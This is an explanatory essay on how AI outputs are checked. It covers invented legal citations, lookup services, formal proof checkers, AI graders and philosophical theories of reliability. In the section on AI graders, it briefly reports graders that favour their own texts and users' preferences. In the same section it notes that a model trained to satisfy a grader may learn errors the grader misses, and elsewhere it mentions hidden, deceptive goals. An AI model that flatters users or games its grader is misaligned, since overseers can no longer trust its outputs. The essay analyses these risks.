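Charlotin's database lists court decisions from around the world that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, when Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) was published. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI and doesn't consider the total large. The decline may shrink as he finds more of the recent decisions.

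The database can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured the AI's error rate by giving 92 prompts for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT's default model and looking up over 8,000 of the resulting citations. The share that were invented or had the wrong case name was about 25% in the early models, 1.23% in the best version from 2024, and 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one faulty citation at the 1.23% rate, and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's rate.

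The newest models may do much better. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a non-peer-reviewed analysis in which models released up to late 2026 almost never invented references. This fits the recent decline in court cases, but many people still use older models.

#### What a lookup can catch

Checking that a case exists takes little work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that matches citations against more than 18 million in its database. Other errors take more work to find. A lawyer needs a specialised service called a citator, usually part of a paid subscription, to find out whether a later court overturned a decision. She has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. Recognising a weak argument, such as one that concedes a point unnecessarily, requires a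 lawyer who knows the client and the dispute.

Even an accurate summary of a case may not support the claim it is cited for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source must support the claim for the particular court, place, date and stage of the proceedings. No single citation can confirm an AI's claim that no court has ever ruled the other way. To check it, the lawyer has to search for a contrary ruling, which is the work she wanted the AI to do.

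The errors that courts find are therefore a biased sample. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports a company's analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented cases and 26% misrepresented real ones. If judges and opposing lawyers caught 80% of invented cases but only 20% of misrepresentations, misrepresentations would actually be about twice as common as invented cases. Those catch rates are hypothetical, but judges and lawyers probably do catch a larger share of invented cases.

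Lookups also raise some false alarms. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports a study in which software checked 21.6 million references in scientific papers and flagged 1,135 as suspicious. Two experts reviewed 400 of these and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. The software wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 100,000 sound references, but invented references are so rare that about one flag in seven was still wrong. The software checked only references with a standard digital identifier, so the study doesn't show what share of all invented references it would catch.

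An easy check helps only if someone does it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 in four large collections contain at least 146,932 invented references, and that moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, describes lawyers who were caught citing fake cases in 2026 and then filed a corrected brief with more of them. Some courts now require this check. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) quotes a new rule under which filings must include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

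### Proofs, diagnoses and policy advice

Mathematics offers a much stronger check than law. In a formal language such as Lean, each step of a proof must follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules, and a small program checks every step. Unless that program has a fault, it rejects every invalid proof, so *d* is practically 1. An AI that fails in 99 of 100 attempts is still useful, because the proof that passes is valid.

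A person still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Goldbach's conjecture, which has no widely accepted proof, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote "odd numbers" instead of "primes", the statement would be easy to prove, and the program would accept a valid proof of it, but that wouldn't prove the conjecture. Checking for such errors means reading the statement and its definitions, which is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

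Some diagnoses have a reliable check, but it can be slow or expensive. For the toddlers with belly pain, an ultrasound would usually show whether the AI had read the X-ray correctly, but it would also make the AI's reading unnecessary. For other illnesses, the only check may be a biopsy or months of waiting. A second doctor can give an opinion sooner, but may struggle with the same cases as the AI.

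Policy advice is even harder to check. Suppose an AI advises a city to cut bus fares to reduce traffic. An official can check the fares it quotes, its arithmetic and the studies it cites. All of these could be right and the advice could still be bad, because the effect depends on how people in that city respond. Even after the city cuts fares, nobody can observe what traffic would have been like without the cut.

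People may not even agree on whether such advice shows what it is based on. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (2026), Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 AI outputs on a five-point scale. Most of the outputs were advice for naval situations, such as whether to engage or withdraw. They averaged between 3.4 and 4.2 for qualities such as plausibility and usefulness for action, but only 2.4 for how clearly they showed their sources, assumptions or reasoning. The raters' agreement on this last quality was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They weren't judging whether the advice was correct, which would probably have been harder.

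### AI systems as graders

People can't read everything that AI systems produce, so developers often have one language model grade another's work. The grader may have access to sources that the first model didn't use, and developers can instruct it to look only for errors. But the share of errors it catches has to be measured, as with any other checker.

Liu and colleagues measured how well checkers catch faulty legal citations. They took excerpts from court briefs written before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 case descriptions written by language models. The best checker they report, GPT-5 with access to legal databases, caught 84.4% of the faulty citations. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Some of the sources it needed were in subscription databases that it couldn't search.

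It also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right, was 55%, so only about 41% of its flags were right. If these scores cover all 4,499 citations in the data, of which 1,107 were faulty, it rejected about 40% of the sound ones, and 92% of the citations it accepted were sound, compared with 75% before the check. In a real brief with fewer faulty citations, an even smaller share of the flags would be right. However, the checkers found real errors in briefs that predate language models, so some of the false alarms may be real errors too.

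A grader can also be biased towards certain answers. The analysis that UA.News describes found that newer models favour their own texts over those of people and other models more strongly than older models did. This bias could lower a model's catch rate when it grades its own work. The newer models also approved of users' preferences more often, so a grader that knows which answer the user wants may grade that answer too leniently. Using a grader from another company could reduce the bias towards a model's own work, though models from different companies often share errors too. Magesh and colleagues graded every answer from the legal tools by hand rather than letting the tools check themselves, but two graders agreed on only 85.4% of a sample. An AI grader that disagrees with one expert therefore isn't necessarily wrong.

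Imperfect graders become less reliable when an AI can keep trying. Suppose an AI solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts, and a grader accepts every right answer and catches 99% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the grader accepts 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is about as likely to be wrong as right. If developers also train the AI to satisfy the grader, it may learn to make errors that the grader misses. A formal proof checker largely avoids this problem because it accepts hardly any invalid proofs.

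An organisation can measure the accuracy of the outputs a grader accepts by having experts check a random sample of them. This doesn't require separate estimates of *p*, *d* and *f*. If the experts find no errors in 300 accepted outputs, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. They would need to sample again after any change to the AI or the grader. Checking 300 legal citations would mean reading 300 cases, and checking policy advice may be impossible because the experts might have no way to tell which outputs are right.

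## Philosophical accounts of reliability

A patient usually can't check a diagnosis that her doctor made with an AI's help, and she rarely knows how often such diagnoses are right. Philosophers have long asked, more generally, when someone is justified in believing something that she can't check for herself.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a theory called process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. Most people can't explain how their eyes work, but they are justified in believing what they see in good light.

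*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applied this idea to computer simulations, which often involve more steps than any human could check. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" if the person using it doesn't know all the steps that affect whether the result is right. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can be justified in believing the result of an opaque simulation if the simulation is reliable. They call this view computational reliabilism, and Durán has since extended it to machine learning.

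### Accuracy as evidence of a disposition

Goldman illustrates reliability with an espresso machine. A reliable machine and an unreliable one may both make a good cup today, but only the reliable one is likely to make another tomorrow. Similarly, a program that answers yes-or-no questions at random has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five in a row right. Its measured accuracy would then be 100%, although it is no more reliable than a coin flip.

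Measured accuracy is a count of what happened in particular cases. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) uses "reliability" to mean a propensity, which is what a process would usually do across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't occurred. A diagnostic system can therefore be reliable before it is used on its first patient, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so measured accuracy is only evidence of reliability, and other facts about the system can be evidence too.

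### Three families of indicators

Durán compares algorithms to microscopes. Scientists trust a microscope partly because its makers applied the laws of optics, partly because its users know what they are looking for, and partly because other scientists can challenge what those users report. He sorts the reliability indicators for algorithms into three similar groups.

One family is technical performance, which covers error rates, data handling and testing. For example, developers can check a program's forecast of a disease's progress against the records of earlier patients with the same form of the disease. Poor practice in this area is evidence of unreliability. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, gave patients overdoses after inadequate software testing. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent a software fault from causing harm.

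Another family is scientific fit, meaning how well a system's concepts and methods match established knowledge. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to tell criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 ID photos. Its ranking score was 95%. Durán treats this as the share of faces it classified correctly, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had probably found a real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán argues that this still gives no reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on law and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any established theory of why people commit crimes.

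The remaining family is social scrutiny. A BenevolentAI system searched biomedical data and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be especially dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The team that used the system largely accepted this concern, and further laboratory tests supported the drug's use. The debate therefore helped establish which patients the system's suggestion was sound for.

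Durán considers good technical performance necessary for reliability but not sufficient, even when combined with scientific fit. He also accepts that a system may be reliable in some settings but not others. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. Durán contrasts this with the system's success in the United States, but he also cites reports that IBM exaggerated many of its claims. Agreement with doctors also isn't the same as accuracy, so the example shows that results differed between settings more clearly than it shows where the system was right.

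### What complementarity is evidence for

Ferrario and colleagues extend computational reliabilism to human-AI teams. They treat the human, the AI and the protocol as one process. A patient or regulator is justified in accepting the team's output if that process is reliable for the task. An AI that is unreliable alone can still be part of a reliable team, for instance if the protocol sends its doubtful outputs to a second doctor.

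Their account responds to four criticisms of complementarity as a standard for such teams. The most important is that people can establish complementarity only after the fact, as with any measured accuracy. Even if a doctor and an AI achieved it last year, a software update or a change in how the doctor works could mean that they no longer do.

Ferrario and colleagues also argue that no theory explains how complementarity comes about. Existing frameworks describe what humans and AI systems each know and do well, but not how a team combines two judgements into a better one. Complementarity also concerns only relative accuracy, so a team can achieve it overall while doing worse for some groups of patients. It does not account for how large the improvement is or what it costs.

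To take account of cost, they subtract it from the gain:

*net gain* = *Δ* − *λc*.

Here *Δ* is the reduction in error compared with the better of the human and the AI alone, *c* is the amount of resources the collaboration uses, and *λ* is the smallest reduction in error that the institution will accept per unit of resources. Suppose discussing disagreements with the AI prevents 10 errors per 1,000 patients and takes 50 hours of doctors' time. If the hospital requires at least one error prevented for every four hours, *λ* is 0.25 and the net gain is 10 − 12.5 = −2.5. The team achieves complementarity, but the hospital would do better to use the doctors' time elsewhere.

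Ferrario and colleagues conclude that past complementarity is evidence of a team's reliability, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. If an AI were always right, no team could be more accurate, yet a doctor who always followed it would be perfectly reliable. A team can also be more accurate than both its members and still be wrong too often to rely on. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a forensic examiner who uses software to compare voices. She and the software nearly always agree on the kind of recordings the software was validated for, so working together adds little accuracy. The laboratory can still be highly reliable because it limits the software to such recordings, tests its examiners' skills and has colleagues review their work.

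This lets people use past results when making a decision, but only if the process that produced those results is still in place. A hospital that replaces its AI model loses some of its evidence of reliability, even if the new model is better.

### One patient, several error rates

Any claim about reliability also requires a choice of cases. Suppose an AI reads the X-rays of 1,000 emergency patients, and a hospital later establishes the correct diagnoses. A new patient arrives who is 80 years old, and staff X-ray her in bed with a portable machine. She belongs to several classes, each with its own error rate:

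| Class of patients | Number | AI wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emergency patients | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Over 75 | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| X-rayed with a portable machine | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Over 75 and X-rayed with a portable machine | 20 | 4 | 20% |

If her doctor relies on the AI only when its error rate is below 10%, two of these four rates support relying on it and two don't, though all four describe the data correctly. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Reliabilism judges a belief by the process that produced it, but doesn't determine whether to describe that process broadly, as "the AI reading X-rays", or narrowly, as "the AI reading portable X-rays of people over 75".

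The narrowest class seems most relevant to the patient, but it provides the least evidence. Four errors in 20 cases are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Adding that she has a pacemaker might leave no earlier patients to compare her with. The theorems on conformal prediction described earlier similarly rule out useful guarantees for every exact combination of features.

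More data would make the estimates more precise but would not show which class to use. The philosopher James Beebe proposed in 2004, roughly, that the right class is the broadest one in which no further fact affects the error rate. If only age and the type of machine matter, the patient's rate is the one in the last row. But if the software always gives the same output for the same image, a sufficiently detailed description of the image and the patient would determine whether the output is right. Every class that meets Beebe's condition would then have an error rate of either 0% or 100%, and calling the process reliable would mean only that it was right this time.

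One way to avoid this is to use only facts that the doctor can know before the diagnosis is confirmed. The error rate then depends on her information as well as on the AI, just as the limit on how accurately a family's future could be predicted depended on the available variables. Which rate to use also depends on the decision. A hospital choosing whether to buy the software for all its emergency patients can reasonably use the 8%, while a doctor treating this patient should give more weight to the higher rates for older people. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, quotes the philosopher Buijsman's argument that assessing how reliable a process is requires a method for determining which range of cases to consider. No such method yet works for every purpose.

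### Reliability as a latent variable

Psychologists have a similar problem with latent variables, which are qualities such as anxiety that they can't observe directly and have to infer from test scores. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, the psychologist who had compared experts with formulas, asked how to show that a test measures a quality when no single outcome defines it. Their answer, known as construct validity, is that the quality must belong to a network of laws that connect it to things people can observe. A theory of anxiety might predict that people with high scores will have faster heartbeats before an exam and that their scores will fall after treatment. If these predictions come true, they support both the theory and the test, but if they fail, at least one of the two is wrong.

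Accuracy in a stated class doesn't need such a network, because the ground truth defines it and anyone who has the ground truth can count. Reliability is more like anxiety, since it covers cases that nobody has observed. (Psychologists themselves use "reliability" to mean that a test gives consistent scores, so a test that was consistently wrong could be reliable in their sense.)

To make expected accuracy theoretical in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, researchers would need laws that connect a system's reliability to several observable results. The results might include how accuracy falls as cases get harder, how often repeated runs agree, and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers could then estimate the system's reliability from some of these results and predict its accuracy on a class of cases where nobody had measured it, and a wrong prediction would count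 against the theory.

The ability and demand scales described earlier come closest to this. Computational reliabilism is much further away because it lists indicators without stating how much accuracy should change when one is missing, so it is hard to see what measured accuracy would refute it. Its purpose is to explain what makes a belief justified, not to predict how often the belief will be true.

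Construct validity also matters for the ground truth. Durán describes a system by Caruana and colleagues that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically accurate. But the records reflected the care each patient had received, while doctors assumed the system predicted risk under the same care for everyone. A doctor who sent asthma patients home because of their low scores could deprive them of the care that had kept their risk low. Testing the system on more records of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem.

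### Whether indicators can replace measurement

An indicator is useful only if systems that have it tend to be more accurate than systems that don't, and finding this out requires measuring accuracy. Suppose researchers test 80 diagnostic tools, 40 of which had already passed a test at an outside hospital. Of those 40, 32 turn out to be as accurate as their makers claim, compared with 16 of the other 40. A buyer could then put the chance that a tool is as accurate as claimed at 60% without knowing whether it had passed an outside test, and at 80% after learning that it had.

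This invented example shows both what reliabilists could gain from indicators and what their critics object to. A buyer could use the 80% figure for a new tool without measuring its accuracy again. But the figure comes from measurements of other tools and applies only if the new tool resembles them. It could also fall once buyers start to demand outside tests, because makers of weaker tools might then look for hospitals where the test is easy to pass.

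Durán and Formanek accept part of this objection. Goldman holds that people can be justified in believing a process's results without showing that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require reasons for trusting the methods used to establish a simulation's reliability. For instance, a simulation that needs random starting points depends on a random-number generator, which may be faulty. Each method may depend on another, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain ends. They also count validation among the strongest sources of reliability, and validation usually means comparing results with measurements of the real world. Their theory explains what measurements are evidence of and allows other evidence to count where measurements are scarce, but it doesn't replace measurement.

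Critics can also object that the indicators don't produce a numerical estimate of reliability. Durán and Formanek rank validation above expert opinion but offer no way to measure how much reliability each one adds. Durán leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators. He replies that human knowledge is fallible and that his theory doesn't promise absolute assurance. That is a good reply to someone who wants certainty, but it doesn't help a hospital that would accept a rough estimate.

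Schmidt and Blatt (2026) add in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that computational reliabilism sets no threshold for calling a process reliable. Being right more often than wrong is too low a standard for many decisions. They argue that the required reliability depends on the moral stakes, much as the probability at which a doctor should order an ultrasound depends on how bad it would be to miss an illness.

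They also argue that reliability depends on who is using the output. If a police robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. Ferrario and colleagues partly address this by including users' training among their indicators.

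Humphreys objects that even a very low error rate may not be enough if the errors are serious. If face-recognition software with an excellent record placed one innocent person at a crime scene, he thinks that could be reason to stop calling it reliable. Durán replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is missing, incorrect or inadequate, and he sets out conditions for suspending or revising trust. One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, partly reused from Ariane 4, failed when the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded the largest number the software could store. The software's successes on Ariane 4 did not show that it would work on Ariane 5, because the earlier flights had lower horizontal velocities. Engineers could have found the fault by formally verifying the software. However, a missing check is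 much easier to identify after an accident than before one.

### Whether users need to understand the system

Computational reliabilism implies that a person can rely on an AI without understanding its inner workings. Durán goes further and argues that this understanding can't justify an output by itself, because it only covers how the system produced it. For example, knowing which facial features Wu and Zhang's network used wouldn't make its judgements about who is a criminal any better justified.

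But it could show that they are badly founded. Durán acknowledges in a note that an explanation might reveal that the network had ignored everything relevant to crime. He also describes an image classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on whether there was snow in the background. It could do well on any test in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't. Someone who knew that it relied on snow could predict that it would fail on huskies in winter, without testing it on such photos. Understanding a system can therefore help most with cases unlike those in the test, for which measured accuracy is a poor guide.

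In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that such evidence is valuable but reject the idea that it should decide whether an organisation may use an AI. When hospitals let a surgeon operate, they rely on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of results, legal liability and the power to withdraw her licence. They don't need a theory of her brain. Similarly, an AI could be safe for a narrow use if people can check its outputs, even if nobody understands how it produces them. An AI that people fully understood could still be unsuitable if nobody monitored it.

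The comparison is limited because a surgeon's exams test abilities that tend to occur together in people, whereas an AI can do well on one task and badly on a similar one. Konrad and colleagues recognise this and want institutions to authorise specific uses instead of whole models. They cite an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but, on one complex task beyond its abilities, made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution.

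Konrad and colleagues argue that understanding isn't sufficient, citing a clinical study with a 53-percentage-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazards from a language model's internal state and how well its outputs reflected them. Finding the information inside the model did not mean that anyone could correct its answers. But the result also partly supports the other side, because a doctor warned on the basis of the internal state might catch hazards that the model's answer left out. Konrad and colleagues also think that inspecting a model's internals may be the most direct way to detect hidden, deceptive goals.

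Schmidt and Blatt are more doubtful about doing without explanations. They think explainability may be a moral requirement in many sensitive uses, though they allow exceptions where a real explanation would be too demanding given the benefits of an opaque but trustworthy system. The requirement is partly separate from accuracy, because a defendant might be entitled to know why a judge denied bail even if the AI behind the decision was almost always right.

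Konrad and colleagues propose replacing understanding with six requirements for high-stakes uses: a defined area of use, outputs that someone can check, monitoring, a named person or organisation responsible, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. The institution should withhold authorisation if any one is missing, which avoids the problem of weighing indicators against one another. But the requirements don't yield an expected accuracy either. An appeals process, for example, may correct some errors without showing how many there are.

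Monitoring can show this, at least where someone later establishes the correct answer. But Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that the documents for only 62 included a prospective study after release.
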